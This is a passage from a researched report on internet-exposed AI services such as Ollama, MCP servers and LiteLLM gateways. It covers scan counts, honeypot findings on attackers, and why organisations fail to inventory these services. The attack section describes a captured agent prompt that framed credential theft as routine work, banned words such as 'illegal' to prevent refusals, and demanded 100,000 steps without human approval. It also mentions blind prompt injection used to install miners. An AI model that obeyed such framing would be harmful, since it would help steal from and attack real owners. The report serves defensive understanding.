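| Shodan | 810 million | 68% | 100% |
| FOFA | 3.1 billion | 20% | 65% |
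| ZoomEye | 3.5 billion | 10% | 99% |

Censys removes a service 72 hours after it stops replying, while some of ZoomEye's records were more than three years old. Censys employees designed and ran this comparison, which favours their product. But the test is simple, and a rival could repeat it by checking whether listed services still answer.

Outdated records can't explain why FOFA has 155,423 Ollama listings and the Censys snapshot has only 21,100 hosts. If FOFA's Ollama records were typical of its records as a whole, they would represent 155,423 × 0.20 × 0.65, or about 20,200 live servers, which is very close to the Censys count. But that calculation assumes only 20% of the listed servers were still online, and 80% of the Ollama servers that Hou and colleagues sampled responded.

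In the same study, Hou and colleagues found just over 32,000 Ollama listings that were plain HTTP services on port 11434. This is probably the better estimate for ordinary, directly exposed Ollama servers, which should appear this way because Ollama uses plain HTTP unless the owner puts an encrypting proxy in front of it. It is also much closer to what other researchers found. Hou and colleagues don't explain what the other 123,000 Ollama listings were.

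### The Ollama counts side by side

AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* (2026) reports a researcher's scan from April 2026. longform.social (2026) compared Shodan's and Censys' records on 11 May 2026. The table lists these counts and the main published ones by date.

| Who counted | Date | Method | What the number includes | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
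| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | FOFA records | Listings that matched Ollama | 155,423 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | About March to December 2025 | Repeated scans over 293 days | Every host seen at least once | 175,108 |
| Cisco | September 2025 | Shodan records, default port only | Listed servers, of which 214 answered a prompt | 1,139 |
| Censys | September 2025 | Its own scan, one day | Hosts left after removing likely decoys, of which 1,500 answered a prompt | 10,600 |
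| LeakIX | February 2026 | Its own continuous scan | Servers without authentication | 12,269 |
| AI Productivity | April 2026 | One researcher's scan | Publicly accessible servers | About 25,000 |
| longform.social | May 2026 | Shodan and Censys records | Publicly exposed servers | 25,000 to 30,000 |
| Cyera | 2026 | Estimate in its report on Bleeding Llama | Public servers | About 300,000 |
| Rapid7, as Cornelißen reports | 10 November 2026 | Scan that read the lists of models | Open servers | 7,675 |

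Most counts for a single moment are between about 7,700 and 30,000, and the lower ones come from researchers who removed decoys or required more than an open port to count a server. The totals above 100,000 are not comparable with these, because SentinelLABS added up hosts over nearly ten months, and Hou and colleagues relied on a search engine with many old and duplicate records. Cyera's estimate is at least ten times the spring 2026 counts, so it is implausible as the number of servers online at once.

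Cisco's count is too low to represent the whole internet. Censys found nine times as many servers in the same month, even after removing likely decoys.

The researchers don't seem to have sampled the same machines, because the countries where they found servers differ. The United States had 37% of the servers Cisco found, but only 15% of those LeakIX found and 14% of those Rapid7 found. Rapid7 found the most servers in Germany (1,306), followed by China (1,130) and the United States (1,097). Decoys in American data centres could explain part of the difference, though neither Cisco nor LeakIX describes how it dealt with them.

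### From 175,108 hosts to a daily figure

SentinelLABS recorded 7.23 million observations over 293 days, or about 24,700 a day. If it scanned once a day and recorded each reachable host once, an average scan found about 24,700 hosts, one-seventh of all the hosts it found over the period.

SentinelLABS doesn't state how often it scanned, and the answer depends on it:

| Assumed frequency | Scans in 293 days | Average hosts per scan |
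|---|---|---|
| Twice a day | 586 | 12,300 |
| Once a day | 293 | 24,700 |
| About every three days | 101 | 71,600 |

The scans can't have been much less frequent than in the last row, because about 23,000 hosts appeared in more than 100 observations, which would take at least 101 scans. Even with only 101 scans, the average scan would have found fewer than half of the 175,108 hosts.

Daily scanning is the most likely of the three. Durumeric and colleagues state that Censys checks its known services at least once a day. In a September 2025 snapshot, taken during the same study period, Censys counted 21,100 hosts before removing decoys.

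The total is much larger because many hosts appeared only briefly and some probably changed address. If a home internet provider gave Pellow's developer a new address each month, one exposed laptop would count as about ten hosts over the study.

Decoys may also make up much of the daily figure, since their owners tend to leave them running. If half of the 24,700 were decoys, as in the September snapshot, about 12,400 would be genuine, almost the same as LeakIX's count two months after the study ended. The match is partly luck, but it supports an estimate of roughly 10,000 to 15,000 genuine open Ollama servers on a given day in late 2025 and early 2026.

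### Whether exposure is growing

Comparing one company's count with another's does not measure a trend, because the companies use different methods. AI Productivity compares the 25,000 servers of April 2026 with Cisco's 1,139 and reports a 22-fold rise in seven months. The rise would be 18% if the comparison used the 21,100 hosts that Censys found in the same month as Cisco. Rapid7's count in November would mean that exposure had fallen by 69% since April.

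Censys has better evidence of growth because it made both counts itself. Censys (2026) announced in October that exposed AI infrastructure had grown 63% in nine months. According to Hinton, Censys found 164,088 servers in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026.

An earlier preview by Censys (2026) counted about 183,000 and 294,000 addresses with at least one of 43 AI tools. The final report lowered both figures by roughly a tenth, but the growth rate barely changed. Censys had meanwhile removed some industrial devices from another count in the preview because they were probably not real, so it may have cleaned up the AI figures similarly.

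OpenClaw accounts for much of the rise. Censys counted 54,000 OpenClaw instances in July. If nearly all of them were new since October and are included in the total, they make up about half of the 103,827 added servers, and the other tools together grew by about 30%. Some of those tools grew much faster, and Censys reports that LiteLLM nearly doubled.

Changes to the scanner could also have added to the measured growth. Censys started scanning for MCP servers only in April 2026, so any MCP servers in the July total would look like new exposure even if they had been online for a year.

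The total also depends on which tools are counted. The workflow builder n8n makes up 43% of it. n8n began as a general automation program, and some people who run it may not use it with AI. Many of the servers in the total require a login, so the number that strangers can use may have grown by more or less than 63%.

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a September 2026 count by researchers at Mysterium VPN, who found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2% had an "HTTP authentication gate", which usually means that the server refuses requests without credentials. Open WebUI instead sends every visitor an ordinary web page and asks for the password there, so a test for such a gate could miss its login. Some of the other 98% may therefore require a password.

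The figures support the claim that more AI software was exposed to the public internet in mid-2026 than in late 2025, largely because people had adopted new tools such as OpenClaw. For Ollama alone, they support at most a modest rise. Hou and colleagues wrote in 2025 that public deployments were growing rapidly, but they had counted deployments on only one date and left changes over time for later work.

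### Who gains from a large number

Most of these counts come from companies that sell a remedy. Censys sells tools for finding exposed systems, LeakIX offers alerts about them, and Mysterium sells a VPN. A larger count makes the problem look more urgent and gets more press coverage. Academic researchers have some of the same incentive, since a study of 320,102 services attracts more attention than one of 133,000.

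Vendors don't always have an incentive to report the largest number. Censys competes on accuracy, so it gains by showing that its rivals' totals include many old records. In its Ollama study, it halved its own count and published both figures and the rule it used to remove decoys. Readers can judge that rule, whereas Cyera gave only a total of 300,000.

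## What attackers do with exposed AI services

Attackers often find an exposed AI service within hours. They check which models, tools or keys it offers, then use it to get computing power, steal credentials, mine cryptocurrency or attack other people. Most of the evidence comes from honeypots, which can't show how much harm attackers do to the owners of real services.

### Finding a service

An attacker can find exposed AI services by scanning the internet directly or using a search engine such as Shodan. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that the fraud-detection company Vectoral put online in late October 2026 to imitate Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and within a week 700 to 1,000 different addresses were connecting each day.

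*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), a report on decoys run by the AI security company Pillar Security, found a similar delay. One group of attackers tested services an average of two to eight hours after public scanning activity. If Pellow Freight's developer opened a port in the morning and closed it in the evening, strangers could easily have tried the server in between.

Scanners also check machines that show no sign of running AI. For the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, Santander Pelaez (2026), in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, examined 14 days of logs from a small web host. It ran a few quiet websites, one of them devotional, and no AI software. It still received about 200 requests aimed at AI tools, including:

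- MCP handshakes from 49 addresses, each of them a valid request that a real MCP server could have answered
- requests for a list of models, in the formats that Ollama and OpenAI-compatible servers use
- requests for settings and credential files belonging to coding assistants such as Claude and Cursor

The requests for files could succeed even at a company with no exposed AI service. If Pellow's developer copied a project folder to the company's website, the copy might include a settings file with a key in it. For credential files, the scanners checked only whether the file existed, which saves time when most machines don't have one.

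This evidence comes from only one host, but the scanning was almost certainly indiscriminate, because a devotional website is an unlikely place for an MCP server. Santander Pelaez also takes the 49 addresses as a sign that the scanning was more than one researcher's work. That is less certain, because a single operator can rent servers in many countries.

### Testing what it can do

In *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*, GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, reports 91,403 attack sessions on decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. It identifies two campaigns, which tested the servers in different ways.

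The larger campaign began on 28 December 2025. Over eleven days, two addresses produced 80,469 sessions, 88% of the total. The sender tried more than 73 model endpoints, for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others. An ordinary Ollama server can't run OpenAI's or Anthropic's commercial models, so the sender was probably looking for misconfigured gateways that would forward a stranger's requests to a paid account, as GreyNoise also concludes.

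The prompts were harmless. GreyNoise thinks the sender wanted to identify the model behind each service without setting off an alarm. The last column gives a likely purpose for each prompt:

| Prompt | Times recorded | What a reply could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "hi" | 32,716 | Whether a model answers at all |
| The number of US states | 27,778 | Whether the answer makes sense |
| The number of US states, today's date and the model's name | 17,979 | Which model is answering |
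| An empty message | 8,073 | How the software handles an error |
| The number of times "r" appears in "strawberry" | 2,024 | How capable the model is, since many older ones get this wrong |

Both addresses had previously been used to try to exploit other software, targeting more than 200 flaws in total. GreyNoise therefore attributes the campaign to a professional attacker who was compiling a list of targets. This history makes it unlikely that the campaign was a harmless survey, but the decoys couldn't record what the attacker later did with the list.

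The smaller campaign tried to trigger callbacks, for example by making Ollama download a model from an outside address. The requests came from 62 IP addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of the attacks shared one technical signature, so the senders probably used the same automated tool. Activity peaked over Christmas, with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours.

GreyNoise thinks security researchers or people seeking rewards for reporting flaws probably ran this campaign, because the callback services it used are standard research tools. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes similar requests to the company's decoys as attackers mapping targets. One source of those requests was an exit point of Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. Neither interpretation is certain, because researchers and attackers can send identical requests.

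Some testers also check for decoys. The most common family of prompts that Lenhard recorded was a riddle about how many sheep remain in a barn. The numbers changed each time, so a decoy with canned replies would get the answer wrong. One client sent the same multiplication problem 6,408 times, probably to check automatically that the server was still available.

About three-quarters of the requests to Vectoral's decoys were for lists of models, software versions or the server's status, and only about 6% of the addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate anything. The number of addresses that contact a decoy is therefore a poor estimate of how many people want to use it.

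### Stealing and reselling computing power

LLMjacking means using or reselling someone else's AI models or model accounts without permission. The attacker may use the owner's processor or run up the owner's bill with a model provider.

Some thieves want a model for their own projects. Zenity recorded a group running five AI agents through one of Zenity's decoys after the group had used up its paid credits. Error messages showed that the group had set up the decoy as a backup for its usual providers. Someone who had bought cheap access from a reseller might also run agents through an exposed server without knowing whose it was.

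Cohen and Fogel describe Operation Bizarre Bazaar as a business with three parts. Automated scanners find exposed services, other machines test them, and a marketplace called silver.inc sells access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. The marketplace advertises on Discord and Telegram and accepts PayPal and cryptocurrency. The researchers tied the testing machines to silver.inc and, partly through a greeting on its administration page, traced the marketplace to an operator who used the name "Hecker".

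Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days. Cohen and Fogel attribute these to several attackers, so the total doesn't measure the size of the operation. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for MCP servers, apparently to reach the systems behind them.

GreyNoise's data offers some support for the Pillar account. One of the two addresses in its larger campaign sent 30,514 sessions and belongs to a block of 256 addresses that Cohen and Fogel associate with silver.inc. The two companies may have seen the same operation, but the shared block doesn't prove it, because a hosting company can rent neighbouring addresses to unrelated customers.

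The evidence linking exposed servers to what the marketplace sells is weaker. Testing of a decoy server shows that someone was interested in it, but not that a customer later used it. An open Ollama server without access to outside models can't supply OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so a reseller offering them needs stolen keys, open gateways or its own accounts. In earlier work on this trade, Lenhard described resellers who relied on stolen keys and accounts registered in bulk.

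In Sysdig's view, LLMjacking had become a commercial trade by early 2026, as it says people had predicted two years earlier. Sysdig bases this on Operation Bizarre Bazaar, so its view is not independent confirmation. There is good evidence that someone was selling discounted access and testing exposed services, but there is no reliable figure for how much of the access they sold came from those services.

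### Stealing keys

A stolen key is often more useful to an attacker than the machine it came from, because the attacker can still use it elsewhere after the owner closes the port. QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* (2026) describes a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under one operator's control, that appeared in early July 2026. NadMesh can break into services in more than 20 ways, and its targets include Redis databases, Docker, Kubernetes and MCP servers. It uses Shodan to find the addresses of Ollama, ComfyUI and similar AI programs, and scans those addresses first.

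The operator runs NadMesh much like a commercial product. QiAnXin XLab reports that NadMesh has a web control panel, tracks how many targets get through each stage of an attack, and sends updates to a few machines before the rest.

*New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the botnet's control panel showed a count of 3,811 unique keys to Amazon's cloud. The panel's last 100 records included 47 sets of stolen credentials and 41 lists of models. Because these figures come from the criminal's own panel, they may be inflated or include keys that no longer work. Many of the keys may also have come from ordinary databases and containers rather than AI services. Still, unlike a honeypot count, the figures suggest that the operator took something from real systems.

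Open MCP servers were an easy entry point for the NadMesh botnet. Forkast reports that NadMesh prioritized a tool called `execute_command`, which 39 of the roughly 90 command-running servers in the Censys survey offered. Censys had warned in May that those machines could end up in a botnet, seven weeks before XLab published its report on NadMesh.

Attackers also look for keys in model gateways. Zenity recorded almost 3,000 attempts, from more than 20 addresses, to exploit LiteLLM's function for testing a connection to a provider. The attackers tried to redirect the connection to their own servers so that LiteLLM would send them its master key and provider credentials. LiteLLM's developers had fixed an earlier version of this flaw, but attackers could get around the fix in several later releases.

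An attacker who stays in a system can also collect new keys. In the RAGFlow break-in that Microsoft investigated, the attackers changed the program so that it copied a provider's key whenever a user entered one, along with the name of the model. An owner who noticed strange charges and replaced the key would have sent the attackers the new one. The owner has to remove the attackers' code or rebuild the system before replacing the key.

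### Mining cryptocurrency

Miners are programs that earn cryptocurrency by doing calculations, so an attacker who can run commands on any machine can make some money from it at the owner's expense. XMRig, the miner that appears most often in these reports, can run on an ordinary processor. Pellow's machine B would therefore be useful for mining even though the graphics processor is in machine A.

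In Wiz's 90-day honeypot study, attackers installed cryptocurrency miners on decoys in several ways. Some used the LiteLLM flaw that lets them run a command during a connection test. Others appear to have used blind prompt injection and then had the machine fetch a script from Pastebin, a public site for sharing text. Hosting the script there kept the harmful code out of the request and let the attackers change it without contacting the machine again. The successful sessions ended with the XMRig miner running.

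The attackers also disguised their programs to suit the victim. On a Langflow decoy, one attacker put a miner in a folder with the same name as the settings folder of Claude Code, a coding assistant. An administrator might well assume that the folder belonged on a server full of AI tools.

Microsoft also observed mining in its Kestra case. The attackers could reach Docker's controls from inside Kestra, and used them to read the settings of other containers on the machine, which often include passwords. They then installed the mining program XMRig, and later collected more data and saved it in Kestra's storage, which left fewer suspicious files. A machine slowed by mining may therefore also have had data stolen.

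*Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reports mining through gateways connected to Bedrock, Amazon's service for using models from various companies. An attacker who controls such a gateway can both mine and use the models.

### Using a borrowed model to attack someone else

A hacking agent needs a model to plan its steps. An attacker who runs the agent on someone else's model saves money and stays out of the provider's records, which list the model's owner instead. If the provider detects the abuse, it will ban the owner's account.

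Zenity says the operator who tried to run Strix, the automated hacking agent, on one of its decoys directed it at a real French online shop. Repeated commands to try again suggest that a person was supervising the agent. Companies also use Strix to test their own security, so the operator might have had the shop's permission, though not the server owner's. Zenity doesn't report that anyone broke into the shop.

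On another occasion, someone accidentally sent a session of OpenAI's coding agent Codex through one of Zenity's decoys. The session contained a program for finding public LiteLLM gateways and some of the program's results. The user was apparently using Codex to build a scanner for exposed AI services.

*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a more ambitious agent that Symantec captured in summer 2026. The operators sent their complete instructions to a decoy, evidently mistaking it for a working model. The instructions were to find new targets, break into them, steal databases and credentials, and install miners, for up to 100,000 steps without asking for human approval. The request described about 74 tools, including ones for scanning the internet and controlling a botnet.

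The instructions were also written to keep the model from refusing. They described reading keys and settings files as normal development work and the model as a companion devoted to the operator, and they banned words such as "illegal" from replies that contained code. Markovic says this part was meant for commercial models. If so, an open gateway would be more useful to these operators than a typical Ollama server, whose model is probably too small to use 74 tools reliably.

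If each step took ten seconds, 100,000 steps would occupy an H100 for more than 11 days, and renting it for that long would cost about $820. The decoy didn't carry out the instructions, so the capture shows what the operators wanted but not how well the agent worked.

A day later, the same decoy received a request to decode a string, this time from a different address. The string contained a script for installing a miner, apparently written for servers that manage cameras. The decoy again recorded the script without running it.

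Sekoia, a French security company, reported another case in October 2026. An attacker stole the credentials on a decoy Flowise server and then tried to use its AI agent to analyse real targets. Such use could look like an unusual but valid conversation to a server's owner.

Attackers can also use a model server to attack its users. Lenhard recorded attempts to replace the model on a decoy with another. As with Pellow's chat box, the danger is that a connected program may run the tool calls the new model returns. Lenhard considered this the most novel attack in the data, although only 0.7% of requests tried to change models or settings.

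### Traces on 4,209 Ollama servers

Rapid7's scan of 10 November 2026 offers a look at real servers instead of decoys. The company read the lists of models on 7,675 open Ollama servers and found signs of outsiders on 4,209 of them, or 54.8%. Anyone who downloads or creates a model on an Ollama server leaves an entry in its list, and Cornelißen reports which kinds of entry Rapid7 treated as traces:

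| Trace in the list of models | Servers |
|---|---|
| A name that looks like a scanner's marker, sometimes containing the server's own address | 3,091 |
| A model downloaded from a bare IP address and port | 1,817 |
| A model downloaded through a free tunnel or from a temporary model library | 1,721 |
| The names gpt-4o, gpt-4 and claude-3-opus together, probably on small models | 1,190 |
| An encoded path to a system file, such as the one that stores passwords | 55 |

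A server can appear in several rows, so the figures add up to more than 4,209. Some markers from June were still there in November, so the servers' owners evidently hadn't looked at the list for months or hadn't recognised what they saw.

The markers and downloads are strong evidence that strangers had used the servers' management functions, but they don't establish that all the strangers were criminals. Many of the entries look like the callback tests that GreyNoise attributes to researchers, and one busy scanner could have marked thousands of servers.

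The famous model names are harder to interpret. A thief could rename a small model to sell it as an expensive one, or to satisfy a program that checks for a certain name. But an owner might also rename a model so that it works with software written for OpenAI. So among those 1,190 servers, any with no other trace of an outside visitor may not have had one.

The file paths found on 55 servers are the closest thing to evidence of attempted theft. They pointed to password files, environment variables, Amazon settings and, on ten servers, Ollama's private key. The paths resemble attempts to exploit the Probllama vulnerability, which Ollama fixed in 2024. Rapid7 didn't know which versions the servers were running and didn't establish that anyone obtained the files.

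The scan also found that 79% of the open servers, or about 6,060, listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. Strangers could use such a model on the owner's account only if the owner had signed in. A listed model doesn't prove that the owner had, and a stranger might have added it to the list. Rapid7 sent no prompts to the models, so 79% is an upper limit on the share of servers where strangers could have used a listed cloud model this way. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* states that the scan found no successful abuse of a subscription.

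About 28% of the servers also had an embedding model. Rapid7 suspects that many of these were used to search internal documents, but it can't confirm this from the lists.

Decoys may have affected the results, because a decoy that accepts model downloads would collect the same markers as a real server and might attract more of them. Ransomfeed reports that Rapid7 advises leaving probable decoys out of exposure counts. A list without markers doesn't prove that nobody has used the server, since visitors can delete their entries and sending prompts to an existing model leaves none.

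An owner who finds an unexplained model in the server's list should treat the server as possibly compromised. Cornelißen suggests disconnecting it and saving the list and logs before deleting anything, then replacing the passwords and keys the server could reach and rebuilding it. Deleting only the model would remove the evidence and leave any other changes in place.

### What honeypots can't count

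Honeypots record attackers' requests, so they are good evidence of methods and often of intent, as when an attacker submits instructions for stealing databases. They can also show how quickly attackers act after a flaw is disclosed. Zenity saw the first attempts to exploit a serious LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure on 10 April 2026. Over the next six weeks, nearly 600 requests came from eight IP addresses, progressing from simple tests to attempts to run commands.

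The totals are much less informative, because each study counts something different:

| Who ran the decoys | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions |
| Pillar Security | 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026 | 35,000 sessions |
| Zenity | 2026 | Nearly 10,000 attack attempts |
| Symantec | 2026 | More than 127,000 requests |
| Vectoral | Four weeks from late October 2026 | 426,832 requests |

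A session can contain many requests, and more decoys record more of both. Vectoral's 14 decoys received an average of about 1,090 requests a day each, and the four that Elzer and colleagues ran received about 870 each. Vectoral recorded far more traffic per week mainly because it had more decoys, so comparing the totals reveals little about whether attacks increased.

A honeypot also can't show how many real owners lost anything. It has no customers or genuine data, and its operator may have deliberately installed a version with a known flaw. Attackers may fail more often on real servers where the owner has updated the software or limited its access. But they may also take more, since real servers can hold working keys.

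Microsoft's three cases are the best evidence of real victims. Microsoft recorded commands running on the LiteLLM, RAGFlow and Kestra systems, calls all three compromises, and doesn't describe any of the systems as a decoy. It doesn't name the owners, estimate their losses, or say how many similar cases it has seen.

The other evidence is less direct. The attacker's log that Censys found recorded 97 successful attacks on ComfyUI servers, but some of the targets were honeypots. NadMesh's control panel reported thousands of keys but didn't show whose they were. Rapid7 found thousands of servers that strangers had probably altered, but no confirmed theft. Together, these reports make it very likely that attackers have stolen computing power or credentials from many owners, but none of them names a victim with a verified loss.

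Victims may also not know how attackers stole from them. The owner of a slow Ollama server might blame the model, and a company with an unexpected OpenAI bill might never learn that its key was stolen from an old gateway. Model providers could estimate the losses better, because they can see when requests made with a customer's key start coming from unfamiliar addresses and how much those requests cost.

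## Why security teams have been slow to inventory these services

An asset inventory is an organisation's list of the systems it runs, with their owners and exposure. Surveys suggest that these lists often leave out some AI systems, probably because developers can install AI software without asking anyone and many scanning tools couldn't recognise the newer programs until 2025 or 2026.

### How incomplete the lists are

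Palo Alto Networks, a security company, surveyed 2,800 security executives and practitioners in 10 countries. Riley (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*, reports that 99% had found ungoverned AI in their organisations in the past year, but only 9% could discover and classify it automatically. Even so, 97% were at least somewhat confident that they could secure their AI. Other organisations may keep an inventory by hand, so the share that have one could be higher than 9%. "Ungoverned AI" is a broad term that probably includes employees' use of public chatbots.

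Survey results on AI visibility depend heavily on the question asked. ArmorCode, which sells security software, and the Purple Book Community surveyed more than 650 senior security leaders in North America and Europe. Security Boulevard's *Purple Book Community and ArmorCode Survey Flags Shadow AI, AI-Generated Code Risks* (2026) reports that 90% claimed to have visibility into their AI, while 59% confirmed or suspected "shadow AI", meaning AI that staff use without approval. If everyone answered both questions, at least 49% gave both answers. But in Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Survey 2026* (2026), nearly 70% of security chiefs reported limited insight into how their organisations use AI.

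A security team can have tools that show MCP servers and still lack a full list of them. *Going Deeper* (Trent, 2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which an organisation's Microsoft 365 administration page showed 122 MCP connections, while two of its security pages showed 5 MCP servers. Both numbers could be correct. The 122 were connectors available for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, whether or not anyone used them. The 5 were servers that Microsoft's security software had detected. A server that a developer had set up by hand might not appear on any of these pages.

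Other studies measured approval or control. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported that a Fortune 500 customer had approved 300 AI agents but found 18,000 on its staff's machines (Columbus, 2026, *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*). That count includes coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor, most of which don't accept connections from the internet. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a similar result from the security vendor Reco. Saviynt, an identity-management company, sponsored a survey of 235 security leaders at large companies. In it, 71% said they had AI tools that could reach core business systems, and 16% said they governed that access effectively (Çıtak, 2026, *Only 16% of enterprises effectively govern AI agent access to core systems*).

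Wiz found self-hosted AI software in 90% of cloud environments and self-hosted models in 63%. These figures don't measure how many organisations have failed to inventory this software and these models.

These surveys are good evidence that many security teams don't know about all the AI in their organisations, although the sponsors sell security products. They don't show how much of that AI can be reached from the public internet, or what share of exposed AI services is missing from their owners' inventories. Researchers could measure that share by scanning a sample of companies from outside and comparing the results with each company's own list.

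### Organisational causes

Ollama and similar programs are free, so developers can install them without a purchase order or contract that a security team might notice. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Shadow AI with Cortex Xpanse* (2025) asserts that developers and data scientists set up AI systems outside the security team's view, but gives no figures. The CrowdStrike case is a measurement, but it covers only one company.

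Survey evidence suggests that many departments adopt AI separately. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey commissioned by Zenity, found that most organisations use several agent platforms and run agents in IT, security, engineering and customer-facing teams. A central team compiling an inventory therefore has more people to ask, even if every department followed the purchasing rules.

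Little evidence supports the claim that developers treat these services as experiments. The unfinished installations that Intruder found are consistent with it, but a hobbyist's test at home, which no company's security team is responsible for, would look the same in a scan.

It is also more common to assert that these services lack owners than to measure how many do. SecurityWeek quotes SentinelOne describing the exposed Ollama servers as "unevenly managed, and only partially attributable". That means outsiders can't always tell who runs a server, although its owner's colleagues may know. The Palo Alto Networks survey has more direct evidence about records inside organisations. Riley reports that 53% of respondents said their systems log agents' activity under a developer's identity or personal access token. If Pellow Freight's MCP server used the developer's own database password, the database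 log would attribute the server's activity to the developer and give no sign of a separate program.

A lack of expertise may also slow inventories. Half of the respondents to Pentera's survey named it as a top barrier to securing AI, but that is their opinion, and securing AI involves much more than listing services.

Some software also spreads faster than organisations update their records. OpenClaw's first release with a control panel came out on 5 January 2026. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys saw two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 by 7 April. The April figure is far above Censys' count from a week earlier, so those two counts may not cover the same things. Still, a company that reviewed its systems at the start of each quarter could have found no OpenClaw in January and not looked again until tens of thousands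 of panels were public.

### Technical causes

Researchers have measured most of the technical obstacles, at least in the sense of how common they are:

| Obstacle | How common it is | What misses the service |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual port | More than 25% of Ollama servers, according to Censys | A scan of port 11434 only |
| No domain name | About two-thirds of the services Hou and colleagues found | A search of the company's host names |
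| Answers only to the right host name | 38.5% of MCP services, according to Censys | A scan of IP addresses |
| Tunnel | More than 5,000 Gradio share links at a time | A scan of the company's own addresses |
| Home or telecom network | 32% or 56% of Ollama hosts, depending on the classification | A scan of the company's own addresses |
| Online briefly | 36% of Ollama hosts in SentinelLABS' study appeared once | An occasional scan |
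| Special handshake | Every MCP server that supports only the older versions | A scanner that doesn't know the protocol |

No one has measured how many services each obstacle has kept off an inventory. Some obstacles may matter little to a company's own security team. For example, a team that keeps its own DNS records already knows many of the host names that an outside scanner has to guess.

Some of the Ollama servers on unusual ports used one close to the default, 11435 or 11439, while others used apparently random ports. Censys suspects that the owners were trying to hide them. Still others used ports 80 and 443, where a reverse proxy is a more likely explanation. Moving a server to another port won't stop an attacker who scans every port, but it can hide the server from a security team that checks only the default.

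Tunnels and VPN services can give a company's machine an address that belongs to somebody else. Censys found the laptop with the publicly accessible command line and clipboard at an address belonging to Tailscale, a VPN company. If the laptop belonged to an employee, a scan of the employer's addresses would have missed it.

The handshake also makes MCP servers hard to identify. A port scan of Pellow's machine B would show that the MCP server's port is open, but the program behind it would look like any other web service. The scanner has to send an MCP request to learn that the program can query the shipment database.

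### How late the tools were

The delay before security products could recognise MCP servers is easy to date. After the protocol's release in November 2024, support came in stages:

- Tenable published a check for Nessus, its vulnerability scanner, on 1 August 2025, about eight months later. Tenable's *MCP Server using Server Sent Events Detected* (2025) covers servers that use one particular connection method.
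- Palo Alto Networks announced on 4 November 2025 that Xpanse, its service for finding customers' exposed systems, could detect MCP servers.
- Censys began collecting MCP data on 24 April 2026, about 17 months after the protocol appeared.
- The free port scanner nmap still didn't cover MCP servers or model APIs on 20 June 2026, according to Williams (2026), in *NSE submission*, which offered its developers scripts to do so. Williams calls the connection method in Tenable's check "legacy".

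A team with Nessus could look for some MCP servers almost nine months before Censys started. A team that relied on nmap had to write a check or find one. These dates are measured, but the claim that late tools caused incomplete inventories is an inference. It is more convincing for early 2025, when few products could find an MCP server, than for late 2026.

Checks for Ollama arrived earlier. Tenable had one for copies on Linux machines by 1 April 2025, according to the change log in *Ollama Installed (Linux)*. But search engine coverage could still be poor. In September 2025, Cisco's Shodan search found only about a ninth as many servers as Censys did. The same search returned far more in April 2026, and *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026) attributes part of the rise to Shodan getting better at recognising the software. A company that looked itself up in Shodan in September 2025 could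 easily have concluded, wrongly, that it had no public Ollama server.

### Five ways to build an inventory

Suppose a consultant who has never met Pellow's developer has to list the firm's nine AI programs. Ollama on machine A is public because it was started with the official Docker command. On machine B, Flowise is public to serve the chat box, and the MCP server's port is open to every address, while Open WebUI and LiteLLM accept only private connections. The Gradio demo on the laptop has a live share link.

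A scan from outside the network shows what strangers can reach. If it covers every port at both cloud addresses and recognises each program, it will find Ollama, Flowise and the MCP server. It will miss the private programs, and it will also miss the demo because the share link's address belongs to Gradio.

The cloud account records list the two machines with their addresses and firewall rules, but none of the nine programs, because the hosting company tracks only what it rents out and not what customers install. The consultant still needs the records to make sure that the scan covers every machine. If the developer had rented a third machine with a personal card, however, it wouldn't appear in Pellow's account.

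Network and DNS logs can help identify these services. If machine B often looks up OpenAI's and Anthropic's addresses, something on it probably uses their models, and in this case that is LiteLLM. The laptop's connection to Gradio's share server can reveal the tunnel if the laptop was on the company's network at the time. Ollama contacts a model library to download a model but needs no outside connection to run one.

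Some products can recognise MCP traffic itself. Trent describes a Microsoft service that records calls to remote MCP servers, including private ones that aren't listed in any catalogue. The service generally needs Microsoft's software on each machine and permission to decrypt the traffic, and it can't detect local servers that run as helper processes.

A search of Pellow's shared code finds the MCP server, which the developer wrote, and a settings file that starts the other three programs on machine B. It misses the programs on machine A, which the developer started by typing commands, and the demo, whose code is only on the laptop. Scanners can also look for installed libraries. Tenable's *NuGet Package 'ModelContextProtocol' Detection* (2025) checks for a package used to build MCP software. Finding such a package doesn't show that a server is running or that strangers can reach it.

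A check of employees' machines finds the laptop's copy of Ollama. It can also find the local MCP server if it reads the settings files of AI applications, where Trent says most unapproved MCP servers begin. Each application may keep these files in a different place. Tenable added the locations for one more program, MS-Agent, in October 2026, according to the change log in its *已安裝 Ollama (macOS)*.

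The same kind of check on the cloud machines would help, but it might miss software in containers. In April 2025, Tenable changed its Linux check for Ollama to skip the folders where containers are stored, so it would probably miss Pellow's copy on machine A.

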